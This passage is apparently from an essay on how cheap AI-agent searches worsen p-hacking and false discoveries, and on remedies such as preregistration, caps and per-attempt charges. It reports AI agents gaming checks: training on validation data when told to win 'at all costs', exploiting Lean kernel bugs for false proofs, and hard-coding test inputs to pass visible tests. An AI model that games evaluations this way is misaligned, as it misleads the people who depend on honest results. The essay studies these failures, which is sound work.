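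Large effects are hard to reach by chance because the luckiest result improves very slowly as attempts accumulate. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) calculates that the threshold for a search of 10,000 trading strategies should be only about 1.5 times as high as for a search of 100. A modest increase in the threshold can therefore offset a very large number of additional attempts.

The argument's weakness is that much of the literature does not report very large effects. In the datasets that Chen used, about half of the published t-statistics are between 2 and 4. An agent can reach 3 for about six dollars and 4 for less than three hundred. In the 2021 version, Chen also argues that p-hacking can't account for about 100 published t-statistics above 4. That case relies partly on how people search. If a researcher stops at the first result that passes the 5% threshold, only about one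 false positive in 800 will exceed 4. An agent told to keep searching until it reaches 4 would not follow this pattern, and the extra searching would cost little.

In a 2019 paper, Chen considered whether computers might speed up the search, and replied that journals also demand supporting results, such as a plausible theory and alternative ways of constructing the factor, which computing power alone can't easily supply. That was reasonable at the time, but agents now write the theory and run the alternative constructions too.

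Large t-statistics can also come from mistakes in the analysis, and the costs in the table apply only if the standard errors are right. If the standard error is half what it should be, a t-statistic of 3 becomes 6. A six-dollar search plus that mistake can therefore produce a t-statistic that would cost $8.5 million to find by search with correct standard errors. A very large t-statistic is good evidence against a lucky search, but a reader still has to ask whether the analysis was sound.

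### Benchmarks have survived years of reuse

Researchers compare machine-learning models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of examples with known answers. They test a model, look at its score, change something and test again, often for years on the same examples. This ought to cause overfitting, in which scores improve because models fit the quirks of those examples.

Two studies from 2019 found less overfitting than many had feared. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures (recounted in Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*). Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but improvements on the old tests largely carried over to the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 competitions on the website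 Kaggle, where entrants could see a public leaderboard while they worked and the organisers ranked them at the end on separate data.

Large test sets are part of the explanation. On a benchmark with 5,000 examples, the standard error of a model's accuracy is at most 0.7 percentage points. The luckiest of 100 equally good models would beat its true accuracy by about 2.5 standard errors, or less than two points. A psychology experiment with 20 people in each group leaves much more room for luck. Bertran and colleagues give another reason, citing an argument by Mania and colleagues that the models people submit in practice make very similar predictions, so a long list of submissions contains fewer distinct attempts than it seems to.

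Those findings concerned human researchers, who might have stopped before doing serious damage. Bertran and colleagues tested whether agents do more damage. They gave agents running Claude Opus eight tasks, from predicting incomes in census data to training a small language model. Each agent trained a model, got a score on a validation set, revised its code and tried again, for up to several hundred rounds. The experimenters also scored the models on a holdout, data kept back from the search. On all eight tasks, the validation and holdout scores rose together.

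Their explanation is that successful machine learning strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. To test this, they had one agent summarise the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but had never seen the validation set. The fresh agent roughly matched or beat the original score in 38 of 41 cases. If the original agent had succeeded by fitting thousands of quirks in the validation data, a summary that short could not have passed them on.

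The same agents could overfit when the experimenters encouraged it. When given direct access to the validation examples and told to maximise the score "at all costs", they produced 102 successive best models, of which 38 scored over 10% better on the validation set than on the holdout. Some had trained on the validation examples. So the reassuring result depends on the agent's access to data and its instructions, as well as on how many attempts it makes.

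Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured separately how much reusing the same examples overstates the total gain and how many accepted changes are false improvements, two questions that earlier studies had not separated. A small language model spent 200 rounds improving a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. It proposed up to eight changes per round, and the system used the same 2,000 examples in every round to decide which to keep. Under one of the search methods, the final program was 6.7 percentage points more accurate than the original on fresh data, and the reused examples overstated this gain by less than half a point. Yet 20.7% of the changes accepted along the way left the program no better or made it worse. With 10,000 examples, the overstatement fell to 0.16 points, but 14% of the accepted changes were still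 false improvements.

Reused benchmarks can therefore measure overall progress fairly accurately while supporting many false claims about what caused it. This matters little to somebody who only wants the best program. But a typical machine-learning paper claims that one change helps, and about one in five such claims from this search would have been wrong.

The search also had two advantages that a p-hacker's search lacks. First, there were real improvements to find, so a good share of the accepted changes were bound to be genuine, whereas on null data every accepted change would have been false. Second, when luck inflated a change's score, later changes usually had to beat that score, so the threshold for acceptance tended to rise during the search. In an ordinary significance test, the threshold is still 5% for the hundredth specification.

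### When a computer can check each attempt exactly

Extra attempts do little harm when a wrong one almost never passes the check, as in the earlier example of a wrong program with one chance in a million of passing its tests. If each wrong attempt passes with probability *f*, then *k* of them produce *k* × *f* false passes on average. With an exact check, *f* would be zero.

Mathematical proof comes close to this limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, because a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to infinite speed in a finite time. The agents found the argument about 88 hours after the first one started, having exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every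 step. Quanta Magazine reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

Some of OpenAI's methods would be alarming in a statistical study. The company asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. It encouraged them to try different approaches, passed the most useful ideas between them, and kept going. If the standard of evidence were a 5% significance test, a search like that would eventually produce significant results for both answers, whichever was true. But failed attempts don't increase the risk of accepting a false proof if the proof checker is sound, so readers of the final proof don't need to know how many there were.

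A proof checker's false-pass rate is very low but not zero. Lean relies on a small core program, the kernel, to verify each step. In July 2026, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a kernel bug that a researcher had found with help from an AI model. The bug could let a malicious program prove anything, but it did not affect the stricter checker that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs. Three days later, a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple arithmetic sequence. It relied on another kernel bug, according to the developers' account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three more such flaws that were found through adversarial testing with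 AI and fixed by September.

Flaws like these don't fit the formula *k* × *f* very well, because it treats false passes as independent. An agent that has found a bug can use it every time, and a larger search is more likely to find one. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, report that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug in older versions of Lean. They expect models trained by reward to exploit any loophole that raises their score. Once a bug is fixed, though, anyone can recheck a stored proof with almost no effort, whereas experiments can rarely be rechecked so easily.

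A more common problem is a correct proof of the wrong statement. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement means what it should. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all, and found 398 defects that a computer could confirm. In one problem, the assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion would follow from them. The false-pass rate for such a statement is 100%, so a single attempt is enough to produce a false pass.

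This risk was small for Navier–Stokes, because the problem has had an official formulation since 2000 and many experts could compare the Lean version with it. It is greater when an agent writes its own statements. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistical theory, three wrongly stated theorems survived several rounds of the AI's own review before a human found counterexamples. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) also warns about false statements written by people or by AI tools. But the time it takes to read one statement carefully hardly depends on the number of attempts.

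Most empirical research has nothing like Lean, since no program can tell whether a claim about a drug is true. Software is an intermediate case. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) suggests that tests catch errors in large programs less reliably than Fa and Culjak assumed when they contrasted coding with science. Coding agents attempted 30 tasks, ranging from a simple file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Claude Code passed nearly all of the visible tests, but its pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. One supposed compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in the worst cases they often widened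 it.

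## Capping the number of attempts

If extra attempts produce false discoveries, the obvious remedy is to allow fewer attempts. A cap is easy to state and takes effect before anyone runs a misleading analysis. It also requires neither a statistical model nor an estimate of the effective number of attempts, which is hard to obtain. However much the tests overlap, *k* tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive no more than *k* × 5% of the time. A cap of two therefore keeps the false positive rate for any claim at or below 10%, provided that the researcher chose both tests before seeing the data.

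Gelman and Loken's innocent researcher ran a single test and would have satisfied any cap, yet she chose that test based on the data, which nearly doubled her false positive rate. A useful cap must therefore fix which analyses the researcher will run as well as how many.

### Preregistration as a cap of one

Preregistration caps the number of attempts by having researchers publicly commit to a hypothesis, a method and an analysis before they collect any data. Medical researchers adopted it first, and the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, now has more than half a million entries. Psychologists followed after large replication projects failed to reproduce many published results. In a 2015 project that Vaccaro cites, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

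Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, and Vaccaro takes this as early evidence that preregistration works. It probably does, although researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who questioned the value of preregistering cheap experiments in 2023. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." In their view, preregistration works for traditional experiments because high costs already discourage researchers from searching. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, that a commitment has to discourage searching now that cost no longer does. Although a sceptical reader can also rerun a one-dollar experiment, a prompt that the author chose because it gave the desired answer will probably give the same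 answer again.

Researchers who use Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents state the exact model version, the full wording of the prompts, the rule for discarding answers and how many prompts they tried beforehand. To test several models or prompts, they can list them all in advance, with a rule for combining the results, but must then report every one. They can still explore if they label the work as exploration.

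The template can't stop researchers from searching first and registering only what worked, and Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie about their pilot runs. Searching first is much harder in a drug trial, because the patients' outcomes don't exist yet when the researchers register. But an agent often starts with a finished dataset or studies a language model that anyone can query at any time. Two methods from 2026 try to keep researchers from seeing the results before they register, one by hiding part of the data and the other by waiting for a model that hasn't been released yet.

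### Locking each analysis before its data appear

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* introduces a rule called Lock Before Reveal for agents that analyse randomised experiments. Suppose an online shop offers a discount to a random half of its customers to measure how much the discount raises spending. The estimate is noisy because customers would have spent very different amounts without the discount. An agent can reduce the noise by predicting each customer's spending from past orders. But it can make these predictions in many ways, and if it sees the estimated effect while trying them, it can end up p-hacking.

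Lock Before Reveal divides the customers into batches and allows one analysis of each batch:

1. The agent proposes new ways to predict spending, such as the ratio of recent orders to older ones.
2. The system fits its prediction models to the data released so far and locks them.
3. It reveals the next batch, gives each customer a score using the locked analysis, and never revises those scores.
4. It checks whether each new proposal would have improved the predictions for that batch. Those that would have become part of the analysis of the next batch.

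After the last batch, the average of all the scores is the estimated effect. Over ten rounds the agent could make 36 proposals, but each customer counted towards the estimate only once. The cap applies to the analyses that count as evidence, and the agent can keep searching between them.

The estimate stays unbiased because of how the score combines predictions with what customers actually did. Write *m*₁ for a customer's predicted spending with the discount and *m*₀ for the prediction without it. If a coin toss decides who gets the discount, then

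score with the discount = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) + 2 × (actual spending − *m*₁)

score without the discount = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) − 2 × (actual spending − *m*₀)

Suppose a customer would spend $30 with the discount and $20 without it, so the true effect is $10. The predictions are $28 and $25, which put the effect at only $3. If she gets the discount, her score is 3 + 2 × 2 = $7. If she doesn't, it is 3 − 2 × (−5) = $13. The two outcomes are equally likely, and they average $10. If both predictions were zero, the scores would be $60 and −$40, which also average $10 but are much further apart. Bad predictions therefore make the estimate noisier without biasing it.

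This works only if the coin toss can't influence the predictions. An agent that knew the customer had received the discount could raise her score by lowering either prediction. The lock prevents this, so the estimate is unbiased however the agent searches, even if it sees the estimated effect after every batch.

The 11.1% false positive rate given earlier, for ten rounds of search on the full data, comes from the researchers' test of this rule. They took real databases, added a randomly assigned treatment with no effect, and had each of the eleven language models analyse 240 such experiments both with and without the lock. Under the lock the rate was 6.8%, close to the 7.5% for the models' first analyses alone. The researchers also took the analyses proposed under the lock, reran them all on the full data and reported the most significant. This raised the rate to between 8.8% and 12.1%, depending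 on the model, so the protection came from the order of events rather than more cautious proposals.

A rate of 6.8% is still above 5%, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.9% to 7.8%. Searching can't explain the excess, since the first analyses had it too. Small samples may be one cause, because the method's confidence intervals are accurate only in large samples and one of the four databases supplied just 45 observations per batch. Chance may be another, because if all eleven models used the same 240 random assignments, an unlucky set would have raised all of their rates. In a larger check with 2,000 fresh assignments across ten tasks, the intervals missed the true effect about 5% of the time, as expected.

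The lock also wastes less data than the usual precaution of searching on one part of the data and testing on the rest. When the researchers set aside three of the ten batches for searching, the final confidence intervals were 2–7% wider than with no adjustment, because losing 30% of a sample widens an interval by about 20% and the better predictions offset only part of that. With Lock Before Reveal, the intervals were 13–17% narrower than with no adjustment, which on average is the same improvement as a 40% larger sample would give.

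The method works only if someone keeps the later batches from the agent, so it can't be used once the agent has opened the whole file. The interval is also valid only at a round chosen in advance, so an agent that stopped at the first significant result would be p-hacking again.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Fresh data don't help if the same measurement flaw will reappear in them. Researchers now use language models as measuring instruments, for example to sort thousands of documents into categories, and a prompt that biases a model's answers on one set of documents will probably bias them on new documents too. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that the researcher settle the procedure on current models and then register it, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. She must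 run the final analysis on the first eligible model released after registration, because she can't have tuned her prompt to that model.

They tested the idea on two tasks in which the effect was absent. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and presumably none were. In the other, it read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the days, so the second should have had fewer calories about half the time. They tried 11 configurations, which varied the prompt and other settings, on 20 models from four companies. A configuration counted as a hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

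Most hacks failed on the next model, so the protocol would have blocked 17 of 23 in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice by registering the experiment on 25 March 2026. Seven configurations had hacked the latest model at the time, and six of them failed on the next eligible model, which was released six days later.

The baseline for these figures is how often an arbitrary configuration crossed the threshold. In the diary task, that was 24% of the time (44 of 184 valid combinations of model and configuration), compared with 27% on the next model after a hack. Tuning a prompt on the current model therefore gave a dishonest researcher almost no advantage on the next, which is what a cap of one attempt should achieve. In the review task, the rates were 12% and 26%, so some of the benefit of tuning carried over.

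But both thresholds were lenient. A significance test at the 5% level would have required 59% in the diary task, and only two of the 184 combinations reached that, so the experiment provides little evidence about hacks strong enough to pass a conventional test.

Thomas and colleagues considered several ways to cheat, such as registering the configuration with the strongest bias on the current model or the one that had hacked the most models so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of these hacks. Waiting for a newer model without registering would offer little protection, because four of the six models released after the registration could be hacked by at least one configuration. Real effects added to the diary data were about as easy to detect on the next model as on the same one. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

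A researcher could also register many plans privately and publish only the one that worked. If each hack has a 27% chance of surviving and the chances are independent, five private plans give an 80% chance that at least one survives. Thomas and colleagues point out that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and another, OSF, makes every plan public after a delay. Those rules date from when people wrote the plans, but an agent could easily write five that look different.

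### A cap needs a stricter test beside it

In the example of the 1,000 drugs, 36% of discoveries are false even if a cap of one attempt is perfectly enforced. These false discoveries come from the 5% significance level and the low base rate, neither of which a cap changes. Lowering the significance level reduces the false share more than capping attempts does. The table compares the two approaches, assuming that each attempt recruits new patients and that the effect in working drugs is just large enough to give 80% power at the 5% level.

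| Attempts allowed per drug | Significance level | False claims that pass | True claims that pass | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 204 | 100 | 67% |
| 1 | 5% | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 22 | 97 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 5 | 50 | 8% |

Allowing five attempts at the 0.5% level gives a lower false discovery rate than allowing one at the 5% level and finds more of the working drugs, but it needs up to five times as many patients. Allowing only one attempt at the 0.5% level gives the lowest false discovery rate but misses half of the working drugs. Restoring its power to 80% would take about 70% more patients per trial.

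A cap on attempts per claim doesn't limit the number of claims or improve their quality, so an agent can stay within the cap while testing 10,000 weak hypotheses once each.

### Lost discoveries and displaced attempts

The main objection to caps is that they block true discoveries too. With one attempt per drug at the 5% level, researchers miss 20 of the 100 that work. A second attempt would find 16 of those but would also add 43 false discoveries, so nearly three-quarters of the extra findings would be wrong.

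Researchers would do better to put all the additional patients into a single trial of twice the size. That trial would detect 98 of the working drugs and let 45 useless ones through, while two separate trials with the same total number of patients would detect 96 and let 88 through. Where researchers can collect more data, then, a cap of one attempt need not reduce the number of true discoveries, because it encourages one large trial instead of several small ones.

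The objection is stronger when a search is meant to improve something. Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, and at that rate a cap of 70 would have left it with two. Such a search needs many attempts, so it makes more sense to cap how often it may use the data that will be used to evaluate the final result. Lock Before Reveal does this for a treatment effect.

Caps are also easy to get around. A researcher can run the search on an unlogged machine or under a second account, then make the permitted attempt. Caps can fail even when everyone obeys them. If 20 teams each make one attempt at the same false claim and only significant results reach a journal, there is a 64% chance that at least one false positive will appear.

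### The caps that institutions have adopted

Several institutions have introduced numerical limits because of AI, all of them on submissions. NIH (2025), the US government's medical research agency, announced that it would accept only six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. It cited evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. The limit took effect in September 2025, and UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* lists deadlines under it up to May 2027.

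Universities soon advised their staff on how to work within the rule. UC Davis' *NIH Update* recommended that researchers near the limit consider whom to list as principal investigator on each proposal and also apply to other funders. This advice is legitimate, and it shows how a per-person limit can shift attempts to colleagues and other funders.

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists, announced a limit of one proposal per applicant under its 2027 programme, according to UKRO's *ERC announces changes in its 2027 Work Programme*. The ERC (2026) relaxed some of its new rules on reapplying in April 2026, after researchers objected. Applications for its 2027 Starting Grants then rose by 60%, to 7,710. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026), which summarises a report in *Nature*, mentions AI writing tools as one cause. But the ERC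 had also opened the competition to people up to ten years past their doctorate, instead of two to seven, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the rise came from AI.

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Boboris (2026) explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce papers, which AI has put in doubt. From 1 October, arXiv accepts at most two submissions per person per month. Boboris called the rule a stopgap while arXiv works out good practice.

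The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objected on principle that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have rather than on how much science people are doing.

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was another record and 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by about 1%. One month of data is too little to tell whether submissions would have grown faster without the limit.

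These rules don't limit how many analyses a researcher runs before submitting. They protect reviewers and moderators from overwork, as intended, but they may make selective reporting worse. A researcher who tests 20 false claims will get about one significant result. With no limit she could post all 20 papers, but if she can post only two a month, she will probably choose the one with the significant result. The automated system FARS writes up its negative results, but at two papers a month a single submitter would need almost seven years to post the 166 papers from its first deployment.

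One detail of the arXiv rule may help by discouraging prolific authors from submitting weak papers. Rejected submissions count towards the limit, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), who summarised the rule on Mastodon. A paper that moderators reject therefore uses up half of its author's allowance for the month.

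## Charging for attempts

arXiv's rule in effect puts a price on a weak submission, and money could do the same for attempts. A company that has to pay for a clinical trial has good reason not to test a drug that it expects to fail, and several economists argue that research costs can do the work of a statistical correction. If agents have removed most of the cost, a charge for each attempt could put it back.

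### What an attempt is worth

Suppose a significant result is worth $10,000 to a researcher, counting what it does for her salary and career, and an insignificant one is worth nothing. If she knows that the claim is false, an attempt on fresh data still has a 5% chance of winning the reward, so it is worth $500 to her. In general,

value of an attempt on a false claim = significance level × reward

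On average, she gains from each attempt that costs less than this and loses from each that costs more, however often she has already failed. Miao and colleagues' agent runs cost $1.68 each, and $500 is about 300 times that.

A useful charge must be low enough that testing a claim is still worthwhile for a researcher who doesn't know whether it is true. Suppose she gives the claim a 10% chance of being true and her test has 80% power. Her first attempt passes with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5%, so it is worth $1,250. If it fails, she should lower her 10% estimate to 2.3%, since a true claim would probably have passed. A second attempt on fresh data is then worth only about $670.

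| Attempt | Belief beforehand that the claim is true | Chance of passing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 12.5% | $1,250 |
| Second | 2.3% | 6.7% | $671 |
| Third | 0.5% | 5.4% | $537 |
| Fourth | 0.1% | 5.1% | $508 |

At a charge between $671 and $1,250 per attempt, she would therefore make exactly one. At $600 she would make up to two. At $500 or less she would never choose to stop, because the value of another attempt falls towards $500 without reaching it.

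A charge lets researchers with better reasons to believe their claims make more attempts, whereas a cap sets the same limit for everyone. A researcher who starts out 80% sure of her claim would value her first four attempts at $6,500, $3,929, $1,629 and $770. If each attempt costs $1,000, she will make up to three, while her colleague with the 10% hunch will make one.

These sums assume that each attempt uses new data. Further attempts on the same data are worth much less, so a smaller charge would deter them. In the test of Lock Before Reveal, searching the full data for ten rounds added 3.6 percentage points to the false positive rate of the models' first analyses. With a $10,000 reward, that increase is worth $360, or roughly $40 a round, which is still far more than a round of analysis costs an agent.

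### Matching the significance level to the cost

*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) applies the same rule in reverse, taking the cost of an attempt as given and choosing the significance level to suit it. In the model, a regulator decides whether to approve a new drug, but only the company knows whether the drug works. If the regulator sets the significance level at the cost of a trial divided by the company's profit from approval, a company with a useless drug can't expect to make money from a trial, so it doesn't run one.

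Such a regulator guards against the worst case, in which nearly every potential proposal is bad. An earlier draft, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014), argues that this is reasonable because good ideas are scarce and bad ones almost unlimited. Anyone could think up thousands of education reforms they know are worthless, and with enough tests some would pass. An agent can also produce thousands of hypotheses and, unlike a person, test them as fast as it produces them.

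Tetenov's lecture slides, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), apply the rule to Phase III trials, the large and expensive final trials before a drug's approval. The average cost was $119.2 million and the average profit roughly $802 million, which gives a significance level of 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times the average, so their level should be 2.7%. Tetenov had no profit data for individual drugs and instead used research spending per approved drug, which another study had found to be about equal to profit. If approval depended on one test at the 5% level, companies would have no reason to test a useless drug that would earn an average profit if approved, but they would have reason to test one that could become a bestseller.

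The slides also cover repeated trials. If one trial of a useless drug loses money on average, so do twenty, and picking the best result doesn't help. A company with a good drug that failed through bad luck may still find another trial worthwhile.

For an agent run that costs $1.68 and could win $10,000, Tetenov's rule gives a significance level of 0.017%. A test with 80% power at the 5% level would have only about 17% power at that level, so most true claims would fail. The main advantage of charging for attempts over using a stricter threshold is that it preserves the test's power. Raising the price of an attempt to more than $500 gives the same deterrence while keeping the 5% level and 80% power.

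Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, extend this reasoning to studies that test several claims at once, such as whether a drug works in each of several groups of patients. A common precaution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Viviano and colleagues show that the right correction depends on how the cost of the research grows. When all the tests are equally important,

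significance level for each test = total cost / (reward per significant result × number of tests)

If the total cost is the same however many tests the researcher runs, the appropriate adjustment is the Bonferroni correction. If the cost is proportional to the number of tests, no correction is necessary, because she has paid in full for each extra chance of a false positive.

Real trials fall between these extremes. Viviano and colleagues used published data on 31,000 trials, in which fixed costs made up 46% of the average cost of a Phase III trial. They treated three groups of patients as typical. If we scale the cost of a three-group trial to $100, then $46 is fixed and each group adds $18. The table shows how a 5% significance level changes as the number of groups grows. The last column gives the Šidák correction, which is similar to Bonferroni and is exact when the tests are independent.

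| Groups tested | Total cost | Cost per test | Level based on cost | Šidák correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $64 | $64 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | $82 | $41 | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 | $100 | $33 | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Very many | | about $18 | 1.4% | close to 0% |

For experiments in development economics, the cost-based correction is nearly as strict as the usual ones. Viviano and colleagues examined funding proposals submitted between 2009 and 2021 to J-PAL, a research centre that funds trials of anti-poverty programmes. Doubling the number of treatments in an experiment raised its cost by only about 10–17%. Their formula therefore lowers the significance level from 5% for one treatment to 2.7–2.9% for two, close to the 2.5% that Bonferroni would give.

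An agent that already has its data is even closer to the Bonferroni case, because running another specification costs it less than two cents. Charging for every test would again make the total cost grow in proportion to the number of tests. The charges some economists want and the corrections some statisticians want are therefore substitutes, and a researcher who pays the full charge shouldn't also have to pass a corrected test.

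The model assumes that researchers choose their tests before seeing any data and report all the results, which is fairly realistic for drug trials but excludes p-hacking. It also assumes a separate reward for each significant result. If a researcher needs just one significant result to get published, Viviano and colleagues show that her chance of at least one false positive should be no higher than her total cost divided by her reward. A charge of $500 per test would meet that condition too, since each test adds at most 5 percentage points to that chance.

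### What a payment reveals

A charge deters people who know that their claim is false, so outsiders can learn something from who pays it. In an extreme case from Tetenov's 2014 draft, a drug regulator needs no statistical test. Companies in this case know for certain whether their drugs work, and they earn more from a working drug than from a useless one. The regulator can then approve any company that spends as much as a useless drug would earn, because only a company with a working drug would profit by doing so.

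Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, allow for researchers who are unsure. A researcher who expects at least to break even must believe that her chance of passing is no lower than the charge divided by the reward. False claims can contribute no more than the significance level to that chance. If her beliefs are sound, it follows that

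false discovery rate ≤ significance level × reward / charge

The formula doesn't need the base rate, which is hard to measure in practice, because the researcher's decision to pay takes its place. The table applies the formula to the $10,000 reward. The second column shows how strongly a researcher must believe a claim before her first attempt is worth the charge, and the third shows the false discovery rate among researchers whose belief just meets that threshold.

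| Charge per attempt | Belief needed | False discovery rate at that belief | Upper limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| $1,250 | 10% | 36% | 40% |
| $2,000 | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 4% | 10% |

A charge can therefore bring the false discovery rate below the 36% that remains under a perfectly enforced cap of one attempt, because it deters researchers from testing long shots at all, as well as from making repeated attempts. A charge of $2,000 would stop anyone from testing the 1,000 candidate drugs in the running example, even though 100 of them work. The limit also holds for repeated attempts on fresh data, since a researcher pays for a second attempt only if she still believes in the claim strongly enough after the first has failed.

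The limit holds even if her beliefs are wrong. Bates and colleagues prove that it applies to any group of researchers who, taken together, don't lose money on average. Drug companies probably meet this condition, because they would go out of business if they kept losing money on trials. There is no similar way to check it for academics, because their rewards are mostly reputation and promotion, which don't appear in accounts.

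Bates and colleagues assume that testing a drug costs $50 million. If approval requires two significant trials, a useless drug has a 0.0625% chance of getting through, and the false discovery rate is at most 1.25% for drugs that would earn $1 billion and 12.5% for those that would earn $10 billion. If a drug would earn $100 billion, a company could expect to make $13 million by testing it even knowing it was useless, and the formula no longer limits the false discovery rate. These limits may be too pessimistic, because the model ignores lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who refuse to pay for drugs of doubtful benefit.

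A charge that is too low can fail abruptly. In one of their examples, a trial costs 1 unit and approval earns 100. One company in a hundred has a promising drug, with an 80% chance of working, and the rest know that theirs are useless. If the significance level is just under 1%, only the promising drugs go to trial, and about 3% of approvals are false. At 1%, a useless drug breaks even on average, so the other companies lose nothing by running trials too. If they all do, 93% of approvals are false. In the actual industry, the ratio of useless to promising drugs may be far higher than 99 to 1, since companies abandon an estimated 30,000 candidates for every drug they submit to a Phase III trial.

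### Planting false patterns in the data

Sometimes nobody can charge for a search, because researchers already have the data on their own computers. Echenique and He assume that trying another explanation costs nothing. They propose that the organisation that owns the data publish a copy with random errors added and keep the original to check researchers' findings.

Suppose a dataset records whether each of 100 people has a disease and which of a vast number of genetic variants they carry. Before publishing it, the owner flips each genetic entry between yes and no with a probability of 1%. A p-hacker with no idea of the cause searches for a variant that matches the disease in all 100 people, and with so many variants she finds many. The owner then checks her choice against the original data. The variant matches the disease there only if none of its 100 entries was flipped, which has probability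 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The other 63% of perfect matches are what Echenique and He call baits. She knows that the data contain baits, but a perfect match is still her best choice.

For an expert, biological theory has already narrowed the possible causes to two. She only has to see which fits better, and a few flipped entries will almost never change the answer. The errors harm the p-hacker more because she looks at so many variants.

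Much more noise may be even better. If half of all researchers are p-hackers, the best error rate for 100 people is about 26% by Echenique and He's formula. A p-hacker's choice would have almost no chance of passing the check, while the expert would still nearly always be right. A strict test is still useful with this much noise, because a more lenient one would only let through more of the p-hackers' choices.

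The expert does so well partly because the true cause in this model matches the disease perfectly. The effects that researchers look for are usually much weaker, and added noise makes them harder to detect. An earlier version by Echenique and He includes a more realistic example, the one with 20 candidate variables and 1,140 possible models. With only 20 observations and no added noise, a p-hacker had a more than 70% chance of finding a wrong model that passed. On a scale where a correct policy scores +1 and a misguided one −1, the average p-hacker scored −0.702 and the average expert +0.562. On those figures, society would do better to ignore all such research if p-hackers made up more than about 44% of researchers. Adding noise reduced the harm from p-hackers in this example, but it also reduced the good that experts did.

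Checks against the original must be scarce. In the model, each researcher proposes one explanation. If she could submit as many as she liked, at the 1% error rate she would need, on average, fewer than three perfect matches before one passed. The scheme therefore moves the problem from searching, which no one can observe, to submitting, which the owner can limit or charge for.

The noise also becomes less effective with repeated use. An owner who has to publish the data behind each check could test this month's findings against next month's noisy release, but p-hackers can combine all the past releases to work out the original data. Echenique and He find that the owner should eventually stop adding noise and accept unchecked p-hacking. Some statistical agencies, including the US Census Bureau, already add noise to protect people's privacy, so they could still try the idea at little expense.

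### Rich laboratories and unknown rewards

The stopping rule partly answers the most obvious objection to charging, that rich laboratories will simply pay. A gamble that loses money on average is no better for a rich gambler than for a poor one. If an attempt on a false claim is worth $500 and costs $1,000, any laboratory, rich or poor, loses $500 on average each time.

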